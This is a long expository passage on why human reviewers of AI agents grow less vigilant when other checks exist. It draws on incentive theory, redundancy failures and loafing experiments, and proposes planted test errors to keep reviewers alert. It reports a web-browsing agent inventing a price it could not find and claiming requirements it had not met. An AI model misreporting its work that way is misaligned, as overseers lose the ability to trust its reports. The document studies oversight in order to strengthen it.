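To see why, take a team of two. Under the best plan, each person's last dollar's worth of effort adds one dollar to the output. If one person withholds that effort, output falls by a dollar, so deterring this requires cutting that person's pay by at least a dollar. But the other person could have caused the same shortfall, so that person's pay has to fall by at least a dollar too. Total pay therefore has to fall by at least two dollars, or ten in a team of ten, but budget balance requires it to fall by only the one dollar of lost output.

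The solution is to give up budget balance. For example, each person might receive a bonus if the output reaches its target and nothing if it falls short, even though the team has still produced something. Holmstrom has a principal, such as the owner of a firm, run the scheme. He suggests that firms with partly separate ownership and labour therefore have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the members.

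The theorem applies most naturally to overseers who check different things, so that one person's care cannot replace another's. Full incentives would then require each of two reviewers to bear the whole $1,000 loss, for a total of $2,000. The theorem does not apply to the running example because one fully careful reviewer is enough. Making one reviewer bear 5% of the loss would induce full care, if the other did not take part.

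The solution also assumes that people do not mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that it does not work in general for risk-averse people. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member when the result is poor. This contract can produce the best effort in a wider range of cases than any other contract that balances the budget.

### Nuclear guards

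After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. Extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* describe three ways redundancy can backfire.

One risk of adding redundant components is common-mode failure, in which a single fault disables every component. An extra jet engine may keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. According to Sagan, Boeing weighed this trade-off when it chose two engines for the 777. An extra guard likewise adds protection but may be working for the attackers.

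Another problem is social shirking, in which people become less reliable because they expect others to cover for them. Sagan thought writers of the technical literature had neglected it because their theory came from machines, whose parts do not become less reliable when they have backups.

Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, his name for risk compensation. His main example is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket, the second as a backup. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might make the first ring slower to seal. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the rocket's manufacturer, had supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold made both rings less resilient, and both failed.

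This is Sagan's interpretation of a disputed case. Others blame pressure to launch on schedule, and Diane Vaughan blames an organisation whose rules had come to treat risky operations as normal. Whichever explanation is right, the managers were wrong to rely on a backup without asking whether the cold would affect it too.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had not shown extra guards to be useless, and had not claimed to. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is completely ineffective. If the guards succeed or fail independently, the force's effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards. Bunn kept the rest of the illustration but had each additional guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force's effectiveness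 then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. With a multiplier of 0.95, it approaches 100%.

Bunn found no public data showing which curve was right. He also gave reasons why extra guards might make each other more effective. Guards who would run away if they expected to lose may stand and fight in a larger force. A larger force can also assign two people to each critical task and more easily survive one traitor. He proposed measuring the effect in mock attacks, but acknowledged that guards know when they are being tested, which probably reduces shirking.

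Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three hypotheses in a computer simulation in which managers keep hiring guards until a facility seems secure. The results support two, common-mode failure and social shirking. Common-mode failure made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted guards and worsened the damage from common-mode failure. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode failure.

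The support for shirking is weaker than this summary suggests. In an earlier conference version, Ghaffarzadegan found that shirking alone did not reduce security, and this followed from his assumptions. He set each guard's effectiveness at 70% when the force is 20% larger than necessary, 60% when it is 50% larger, and 55% when it is at least twice as large. Since effectiveness never falls below 55%, managers can always make up for shirking by hiring enough guards. His numbers still imply that, as in the reviewer example, a small increase in guards can do harm even where a large one helps. A force 20% larger than necessary has only 84% of the required strength, while one twice the necessary size has 110%.

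People often blame the number of reviewers when an error survives many reviews. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspected that the reviews failed partly because so many people took part, and that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of catching the error.

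The running example does not support him. Each of 100 reviewers would catch only about 3% of harmful actions, but together they would miss only 4%. If starting to pay attention has a cost, as in the earlier variant that adds 10 cents times e to the cost of effort, the missed share stays above 12.5% with any number of reviewers, but it is still lower than with one. Shirking alone is therefore a doubtful explanation for Genesis. The reviewers may have shared a blind spot, which the example rules out by assuming that they err independently.

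### The helicopters

*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004), another reply to Sagan, argued that the designers of a safety system make assumptions that may not hold once people operate it. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, describes a case in which two American F-15 pilots both checked a target and neither check worked. On April 14, 1994, the pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq that they had mistaken for Iraqi aircraft, killing all 26 people on board.

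Each pilot made a single pass, at a speed and distance that made him unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot decided that they were Iraqi. A timeline in The Virginian-Pilot reports that the second pilot could not identify them but radioed "Tally 2", which the lead pilot took as confirmation. The second pilot never corrected him. Both pilots had twice reported that they could not identify the helicopters electronically. The crew of a radar plane that was supposed to identify unknown aircraft knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not warn the pilots.

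Free riding might explain the hurried passes, if each pilot was counting on the other to look properly. But the Air Force's investigators blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from commanders and included mistakes by the radar crew. A misunderstood radio call can also reduce two checks to one without either pilot deciding to take less care.

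## What experiments find when people share checking with a machine or a colleague

The models predict that a reviewer who would catch 80% of harmful actions alone will take less care and catch 44% when an equally able colleague also checks, and 8% when a monitor stops nine in ten of the errors that get through. Experiments test such predictions by comparing people who check alone with people who share the job. Psychologists call lower individual effort on a shared task "social loafing", whatever its cause. Free riding is one possible cause, but people may also loaf without calculating anything.

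In the classic experiments, which tested physical tasks rather than checking, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, summarises later findings that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. A reviewer who duplicates the work of an excellent monitor therefore seems likely to loaf.

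Most of the experiments with machines described here put the machine first, whereas the reviewer in the running example works before the monitor.

### Checking after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to find defects in images of circuit boards. About half of them worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected their boards, and they had to find the defects it had missed and remove any mistaken marks. The robot only appeared to photograph the boards, and the researchers supplied its results.

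Everyone saw the same 320 images, which contained 96 defects, such as cracked capacitors and faulty soldering. A blur covered each image except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the program could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took. People in the robot group also saw red marks on 91 of the defects, or 94.8%. The five unmarked defects were all in the last 80 images, after the robot had missed nothing in the first 240.

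People who checked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Yet both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each board, and their search times did not differ significantly. Both sped up during the session, from about 19 seconds per image to 11. Afterwards, the groups gave similar ratings of their effort, their performance and how responsible they had felt.

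The running example treats care and the chance of catching an error as one quantity, e, but in this experiment the chance of catching an error fell while the visible signs of care stayed the same. The researchers suspect that people working with the robot kept moving the square across the board but paid less attention to what it revealed. They cite an earlier study in which users of an automated aid missed its error even though they had opened the information that would have exposed it. In another, most of the pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

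Nobody measured inattention directly, so it is an inference. If the inference is correct, a company that judges reviewers by the time they spend or the files they open could miss a decline in vigilance. The company would have to measure how many errors they catch, which is difficult when it does not know where the errors are.

The decline was also far smaller than the model predicts. A purely calculating reviewer working with a check that catches 94.8% of errors would find about 4% of the rest, but these participants found 66%. Together, the robot and the person missed about 1.7 defects out of 96, assuming that people left the robot's correct marks in place. A person working alone missed about 19. If people had stayed as vigilant as they were alone, the pair would have missed about 0.8, so the drop in vigilance cancelled only about 5% of the benefit of adding the robot.

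The difference may arise partly because the model's reviewer checks only to avoid a share of the loss. The students took part for course credit and lost nothing when a defect got through, so presumably a sense of duty, interest in the task or the feeling of being watched kept them searching.

The evidence for any decline is weak. The final sample was 42 students aged 22 to 30, enough to detect only a large difference between the groups. The comparison is also based on just five defects. The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07. The researchers add that people in a laboratory assume someone is analysing their behaviour, so they may loaf less there than at work.

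Even if the decline is real, sharing the task may not have caused it. Automation complacency could produce much the same decline. In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues reported that people doing several tasks at once were poor at noticing when constantly reliable automation failed. The circuit-board participants had also seen a long run of perfect results. However, they had only one task, and Cymek cites research in which people with nothing else to do missed fewer of a machine's errors. Unmarked defects were also rare, which could have made participants search less attentively.

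Working alongside a robot may not be enough to make people loaf. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls of a given number and colour, either alone, with a human partner or with a robot. The partner worked at the same time, put finished bags in the same box as the participant and checked nothing. Neither the number of bags nor the number of mistakes differed between conditions, though people tended to report the least effort when working with the robot. Onnasch and Panayotidis suggested that their measures might have been too crude, or that participants had hardly felt part of a team.

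### Checking after a colleague

People also check less carefully after another person has checked, at least when they have reason to trust the earlier check. Cymek describes a laboratory study in which participants looked for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. Participants spent less time and missed more errors than people who worked alone when the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the reviewer was less reliable.

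Trust seems to depend more on what people see of a checker's work than on the checker's reputation. In another study, people searched ultrasonic images of a copper component for cracks and other flaws after a colleague had checked them. The researchers told some participants that the colleague was highly experienced, although the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws. These participants found as many flaws as those who were told nothing about the colleague's experience. A company's praise for its monitor might therefore influence reviewers less than the errors they see the monitor miss, if they get to see any.

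Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested whether seeing the first checker's verdicts affects how the second checker works. Participants did three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including a quality check that they did either alone or as one of two people in sequence. In one experiment, the second checker saw the first checker's verdicts, which were almost always right. These second checkers verified less and less as the session went on, and they missed more defects than people working alone. In the other experiment, the second checker did not see the verdicts, and neither checker loafed.

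This suggests that people become careless when they see the results of another check, and that knowing about the check is not enough. The second checkers also did not seem to be dividing the labour sensibly, because they did not put the effort they saved into the task that only they were responsible for. Even so, in both experiments the two checkers together caught more defects than one person did.

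Cymek followed this with two experiments on a task that resembled reading mammograms, in which inspectors had no other work to do. In the experiment where second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they searched the images for significantly less time but detected as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In the circuit-board experiment, detection fell even though search time did not. Search time was therefore a poor guide to detection in both cases, although second inspectors in the mammogram-like task could also confirm targets that their partners had already marked.

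Hospitals also use double-checking. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and two nurses or doctors may calculate the same drug dose. If each person catches 70% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 91%. The studies Cymek reviews found smaller and less consistent gains. Some reported that double reading found slightly more cancers than single reading, one found no difference, and one concluded that the extra false alarms outweighed the benefit of detecting more cancers. Hiding the first radiologist's result from the second led to marginally better detection and slightly more false alarms, which is consistent with the chemical-plant result.

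In interview studies of medication checks, the reported risks include feeling less individually responsible, deferring to senior colleagues and skipping checks when time is short. The mammography studies cannot show whether loafing explains their weak results, because none measured effort or separated first readers from second readers. Another possible explanation is that both radiologists find the same cancers hard to see, so a second reading adds little.

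### When another check will follow

In the experiments described so far, the other check came first. The theory is about a person who checks first and knows that someone or something else will check afterwards, and few experiments have tested that case. Cymek wrote in 2024 that there was very little experimental research on loafing in redundant checking, and that most of it concerned people who work at the same time.

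The few relevant results do not support the prediction. In another study with ultrasonic images, people who assumed a second inspection would follow detected as many flaws as people working alone. First checkers in the chemical plant did not loaf, whether or not their partners could see their verdicts. In Cymek's other experiment, about 20 people searched images alone and 40 worked in pairs without seeing each other's marks. She had expected both members of a pair to loaf, but found no sign that either did.

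Cymek chose her sample size to detect large differences between groups, so she would probably have noticed a decline as large as the model predicts. She could have missed a decline of a few percentage points.

One explanation is that the model leaves out how people expect others to judge them. Participants in an experiment know that the program records what each person finds, so those who want a good record have the same reason to look carefully no matter who checks next. Cymek and Manzey had expected first checkers not to loaf when their partners could see their verdicts, because their work would then be open to evaluation.

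Experiments in which two people monitor a machine at the same time give this explanation some support. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found that people with a partner cross-checked the automation less and were more likely to miss its unexpected failures. The effect was smaller among people who expected the researchers to track their individual performance and report it to them afterwards.

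In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who worked with a partner and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than individuals. When people expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as they would have alone, and pairs outperformed individuals.

Pairs without feedback did worse than loafing alone would predict. If each member found 25% fewer failures than a lone participant, and the two missed failures independently, the pair should still have found more than a lone participant unless lone participants found more than about 89% of failures. Perhaps partners were checking the same things at the same moments, though chance differences between small groups could also have hidden an advantage.

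It may then matter a great deal to the reviewer whether the company traces each blocked action to the person who approved it or, as in the model, lets the monitor remove the error without tracing it to anyone.

There are other reasons not to apply these results directly to AI oversight. The later checkers were other people, and in Cymek's experiment without shared marks, participants knew nothing about their partners' ability. A reviewer who knows that a monitor catches 90% of errors has a much stronger reason to relax. The sessions were also short, whereas a reviewer who does the job for months could learn that careless approvals have no consequences.

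### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people relax because a machine is good, they should relax more when it is better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

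Some recruiters worked without help. The rest saw a program's recommendation before they decided, and their program was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. They knew how accurate it was supposed to be, practised with it and received feedback. The main results cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

In Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter can follow the program or investigate, which always finds the right answer but lowers the recruiter's payoff by C. If a correct decision is worth 1 and C is 0.2, the recruiter investigates only when the program has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. With a useless program, the recruiter always investigates, provided that guessing is risky enough, and so makes no errors. A perfect program also leads to no errors, although the recruiter never investigates. Errors occur only between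 these extremes, so accuracy first falls and then rises as the program improves. Similarly, in the running example, the most errors get through when the monitor is mediocre.

Recruiters with the 75% program spent more time on each application than those with the 85% program. They also scored higher on a measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it. The difference in how often the two groups made the right decision was not statistically significant.

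More surprisingly, recruiters with the 75% program also spent more time than those with no program. If AI advice only replaced human effort, recruiters without it should have spent the most time. Recruiters may have spent the extra time questioning the weak advice, especially the experienced ones, who accounted for much of the effect.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, criticises how others have read the experiment. He quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which claims that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Dell'Acqua found that AI advice improved accuracy on average, whatever its quality. Collins derived these figures from the paper's results:

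| Program | Program's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Lower quality | 75% | 75.4% |
| Higher quality | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better program would have done best by following every recommendation, but they overrode some and introduced more errors than they corrected. Inattention therefore doesn't fully explain their performance. Collins argues that people should not be doing such simple prediction tasks at all. Dell'Acqua also estimates that following the better program more often reduced accuracy, but this is hard to reconcile with the 85% accuracy a recruiter could have achieved by always following it.

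Collins also doubts that the result would replicate. The difference on the confidence measure only just reached statistical significance, and only after further controls. The descriptions of the programs also differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One program was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other to have performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so nobody can tell whether the wording or the percentage mattered. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

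Those findings are more relevant to oversight, since they suggest that people adjust their effort to how good they believe a machine is. But the accuracy figures show that a human layer can also do harm by rejecting good work. The reviewer example leaves out this possibility, because more care there always means fewer errors.

### People overseeing AI agents

A recruiter could compare each recommendation with a short application, but someone who oversees an AI agent often has to judge a long piece of finished work, sometimes after automatic tests have already passed it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment on silent defects mentioned earlier, in which 36 people each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an obvious defect that made the tests fail, and in two it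 contained a silent defect that the tests did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome. They did some checking beyond the required tests in nearly all the tasks, and the researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
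| Relied on the automatic tests alone | 6 |
| Did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived.

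People spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the silent defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Time was more closely related to success than in the circuit-board experiment, but the extra time may have been a result of finding the defect rather than a cause, because understanding and repairing a defect takes time. Successful participants also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate success from failure.

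Low effort cannot explain all of these misses. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, so skill mattered too, although only six participants were beginners. Fading attention is an unlikely explanation, because the success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their first three tasks. Feedback may have made them more careful, or they may have learned what to look for.

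A visible failure also seemed to make people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came directly after one with an obvious defect, but only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects after seeing an obvious one than before. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore treat the pattern as suggestive.

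The experiment cannot show how much the passing tests reduced vigilance, because no group worked without them. Some participants said they relied on the tests, and one assumed the code was correct once it had passed them. The same researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described both deliberate and unnoticed lapses in checking. One person who knowingly skipped checks on unimportant work called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others only realised they had stopped checking when something went wrong. Moral hazard could explain the deliberate lapses, but it doesn't describe the unnoticed ones well.

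In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked whether a better display would help people find an agent's errors. They ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The agent gave a wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts. In six, it had made up an estimate for a price it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

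In the other two studies, people reviewed the agent's work after it had finished. The researchers first tried three ways of summarising that work. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

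The researchers then built an interface around the list of requirements and tested it against the agent's ordinary record of its steps. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. People who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

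The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the ticks contributed to the false confidence. A reviewer could easily mistake them for the result of an earlier check, although they only repeated the agent's own account. Participants could also use an unrestricted browser, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday use, so reviewers at work might find fewer errors than these participants did.

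### Feeling responsible

If other layers make a reviewer feel less responsible for harm, they lower s, the reviewer's share of the loss, which weakens the incentive to check. *Don't blame me* reports an experiment on this in which 274 people each watched ten short videos of a delivery drone running into trouble. In each video, the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions.

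For some participants, an AI safeguard had already ruled out two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. It never removed the correct action in the earlier videos. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience a failure. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

Only people with a single available action felt less responsible; those with two options felt about as responsible as those with all six. People with one option could still refuse to act, but almost nobody did, and refusing would not have saved the drone. The one-option group also felt that they knew less about the situation and had done less to cause the crash. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the developer, so participants did not simply shift the blame there.

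When a monitor checks after a reviewer, the reviewer still has a real choice between approving and rejecting, so on this evidence they might still feel responsible. But a mistaken approval no longer leads directly to harm, which could weaken their sense of having caused the damage. The drone experiment had no later safeguard, so it did not test this effect, and its crashes hurt nobody.

Feeling responsible may also do less to keep people vigilant than one would hope. The students who checked circuit boards after the robot said they felt responsible for the task, and their ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly from those of the students who worked alone. But they found fewer of the defects that the robot had missed.

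## Paying for attention when errors are rare

If feeling responsible is not enough to keep a reviewer vigilant, the company could pay for good results, since it cannot see how carefully anyone reads. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they called the human-AI contracting paradox. When the AI is rarely wrong, a careless reviewer gets nearly the same results as a careful one, so only a very large reward makes care worthwhile.

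### Why a better AI costs more to check

Suppose there is no monitor, the reviewer bears no share of any loss, and the company pays a reward R for every action that turns out correctly. An action turns out badly only if it is harmful and the reviewer misses it, so the reviewer expects to earn R(1 − p(1 − e)) per action. As before, the reviewer takes more care until the gain from a little more, pR, equals its cost, ke. To obtain a vigilance of e, the company therefore has to pay

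R = ke/p

With k at $1, the table shows what half vigilance (e = 0.5) would cost.

| Agent's error rate p | Reward per correct action | Expected pay per action | Expected loss that half vigilance prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.50 | $2.25 | $100 |
| 2% | $25 | $24.75 | $10 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $0.50 |

Half vigilance costs the reviewer only 12.5 cents of effort. With an error rate of 2%, the company would have to pay $24.75 to get it, which is more than the losses it prevents. The company would spend nearly all of this money on actions that would have been correct anyway.

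A less reliable agent can therefore be cheaper. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, a $5 reward induces full care, so no errors get through and the company pays $5 an action. If it is wrong 2% of the time, full care would cost $50, and the company does better to skip review and accept an expected loss of $20 an action. A more reliable agent costs the company less than the 20% one only if its errors are extremely rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, the expected loss without any review is $1 an action.

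Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, draws much the same conclusions from Bastani and Cachon's work. A firm may delay adopting advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Qi and Wang cite a related result by Guan and colleagues that the machine that is most accurate by itself may not give the best results once people respond to it.

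The paradox depends on the assumption that pay can never be negative. In the running example, the reviewer bears $40 of each loss, which works like a fine. At an error rate of 2%, a fine of $25 for each missed error would produce half vigilance, and the reviewer would expect to pay 25 cents an action. At an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would have to be $500, though the expected payment would still be 25 cents. But a company may be unable to collect $500 from someone who earns well under a dollar an action.

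Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, make the same assumption about pay and find a second way AI can raise the pay needed to get careful work. In their model, careful work always succeeds and minimal work sometimes fails. The bonus for success must be at least the extra cost of careful work divided by the chance that minimal work fails. If careful work costs the worker an extra 10 cents and minimal work fails 2% of the time, the bonus must be at least $5. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI reduces the effort of minimal work more than that of careful work. If the extra cost of careful work grows to 15 cents as a result, the minimum bonus rises to $7.50, even though careful work is no harder than before. The firm may then settle for minimal work when careful work would create more value, and both the firm and the worker can end up worse off.

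One remedy is to make errors easier to anticipate. Knowledge at Wharton advises firms to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose all of the agent's errors fall within a recognisable tenth of its actions. The overall error rate is still 2%, but the rate within that tenth is 20%. The company can offer $2.50 for each correct action there and nothing elsewhere. It then still catches half of the errors, but pays an average of about 23 cents an action instead of $24.75.

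### Can a cleverer bonus help?

Yin and colleagues asked whether rewarding accuracy differently would avoid the problem. Their first theorem covers linear pay, in which each correct item adds a fixed amount. For a person who does not mind risk, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C depends on the effort the company wants. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case of this theorem.

The theorem also covers random spot checks. If the company checks 5% of actions and pays only for those, the reward for a correct action has to be 20 times as large. With a 2% error rate, that reward is $500, and expected pay is still $24.75. Most checked actions contain no error, so passing a check is weak evidence of care.

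The second theorem covers any rule that makes pay depend only on which outputs were correct and on chance, including bonuses for overall accuracy and for agreement with other reviewers. Expected pay must still grow without limit as p approaches zero, but perhaps much more slowly. For someone who does not mind risk, the lower bound on expected pay is proportional to the logarithm of 1/p. In the example, it rises from about 98 cents an action at an error rate of 2% to $1.73 at 0.1%.

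The proof requires one pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate. A company that knows the error rate can do better by paying a bonus for long runs without errors. At an error rate of 2%, it could pay about $41 whenever no errors get through in 50 actions, and at 0.1%, about $824 whenever none get through in 1,000. Either bonus induces half vigilance for an average of about 50 cents an action. But the company has to find out whether every action in the run was correct, and the reviewer gets nothing in about 40% of runs. If the run length stays fixed while errors become rarer, the required pay again grows without limit.

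A backstop makes rewards for accuracy even more expensive when those rewards depend on the final output. In the running example, a monitor that catches 90% of the errors the reviewer misses lowers the effective error rate to p(1 − β), or 0.2%, so the reward needed for half vigilance rises from $25 to $250 per correct action.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the company plant errors and pay the reviewer to find them, rather than rely on the agent's own errors. They call the cases with planted errors sentinel tasks.

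1. For each action, the company decides at random whether to plant an error, with a probability of 5%.
2. If it does, it replaces the agent's proposal with one it knows to be harmful, and makes sure that this proposal cannot take effect even if the reviewer approves it.
3. The reviewer knows the rate and the bonus, but not which actions contain planted errors, and has to decide how carefully to check each one.
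4. The company pays $10 for each planted error the reviewer catches.

Write ρ for the planting rate and b for the bonus. More vigilance raises the expected bonus at a rate of ρb, or 50 cents, and raises the cost of effort at a rate of ke. The reviewer therefore chooses

e = ρb/k

which is 0.5. The company pays $10 on 5% of actions, and only for the half that the reviewer catches, so the expected cost is 25 cents an action. The agent's error rate does not appear in the formula, and neither does the monitor's catch rate. The same vigilance costs 25 cents whether the agent is wrong 2% of the time or 0.1%. The scheme is cheap because a reviewer who catches a planted error has shown some care, while one who approves a harmless action has shown almost nothing.

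The bonus also adds to any incentive the reviewer already has. With a 90% monitor and a 4% share of the loss, the reviewer's vigilance was 0.08. Planted errors raise it to about 0.58, and the company's expected loss falls from $1.84 an action to about 85 cents. The bonuses cost 29 cents an action. These figures leave out the cost of preparing the planted errors and paying reviewers for the time they spend on them, so the actual saving is somewhat smaller.

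A company could plant errors in 1% of actions and pay reviewers $50 for each one caught. This would motivate risk-neutral reviewers as much as smaller, more frequent bonuses with the same expected payout, but risk-averse reviewers would respond less to it.

Yin and colleagues also work out the best bonus for a company that buys data labels to estimate a statistic. With the same cost of effort as in the example, the best vigilance is the square root of the fixed payment per task, in dollars. If that payment is 25 cents, it is 0.5, and the company spends as much on bonuses as on fixed pay. This result does not carry over to safety, because a company cannot undo a harmful payment by reviewing other payments, as a statistician can compensate for careless labels by buying more of them.

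In simulations with survey and protein data, the scheme needed 70% to 80% less money than the alternatives to reach the same statistical precision. It still did better when the simulated workers made only a quarter to three quarters of the effort the company expected. However, the simulations assume that workers respond to bonuses as the formula predicts. The company's savings depend on that assumption, which the simulations cannot test.

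### When reviewers can spot the planted errors

The scheme depends mainly on reviewers being unable to tell planted errors from real ones without checking the work. If they can spot every planted error at a glance, they collect the full bonus and have no reason to examine anything else.

It is also expensive if the reviewer can recognize only some of the planted errors. Suppose half of them are obvious. The reviewer catches these without effort, and only about 2.6% of the remaining actions contain a planted error, so vigilance on ordinary work falls from 0.5 to 0.26. The company's cost rises to 31 cents an action because it pays for all the obvious ones. The company would record a 63% catch rate for planted errors, although the reviewer catches only 26% of real errors.

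Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make planted errors convincing. A company can reuse mistakes that its AI made in the past and that people corrected. These look exactly like real errors because they are real, but the company needs enough of them. It can also alter the AI's correct outputs, which is easier to do at scale but may leave recognisable signs. If the label is a number, a careful worker may accept a small alteration, while a large one stands out.

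Planted errors don't always have to match real ones closely. In proofreading, for example, most of the work is reading the text, and correcting a mistake takes little time. A planted mistake that is unusually easy to correct can still encourage careful reading if it is as hard to find as a real one.

A company can plant only the kinds of harmful action it already knows about. If a new kind of harm requires a different check, such as comparing several harmless-looking actions, the bonus gives reviewers no reason to make that check and may draw their attention away from it.

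### Testing the monitor

The idea of planting faults to motivate an inspector is older than these models of AI. The economist David Rahman studied a general version in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), in which an employer pays a monitor to check that a worker is working. If the worker always works, the monitor can correctly report that all is well without looking. Rahman's solution is for the employer to secretly ask the worker to shirk on rare occasions and reward the monitor for reporting it.

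The employer can make the requested shirking as rare as it likes but cannot eliminate it, and the reward must grow as the shirking becomes rarer. The sentinel formula has the same property. If the company plants errors in only 0.1% of actions, it needs a $500 bonus to obtain half vigilance. The worker must keep the employer's request to shirk secret, since a monitor who is warned has no need to watch.

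Airports use a similar method, called threat image projection. Software inserts stored images of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. This gives the airport a record of each screener's performance and lets screeners see threats more often.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when no bonus is involved. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, reports an experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, the same group found that rarity had mostly made people less willing to report a target, and that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback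 helped. Planting images of threats may therefore produce more false alarms as well as more detections. These were laboratory experiments, so they do not show how much planted images improve detection at airports.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who wants to catch errors also has to be able to, and rare errors give less practice. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that chooses how much of its work to route through a person when an AI system could do it better. The person takes over when the AI fails. Skill erodes when the AI does the work, and grows when the person is involved and the AI sometimes fails. To keep skill constant, the firm has to involve the person in a share of the work equal to

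h = γ/(φπ + γ)

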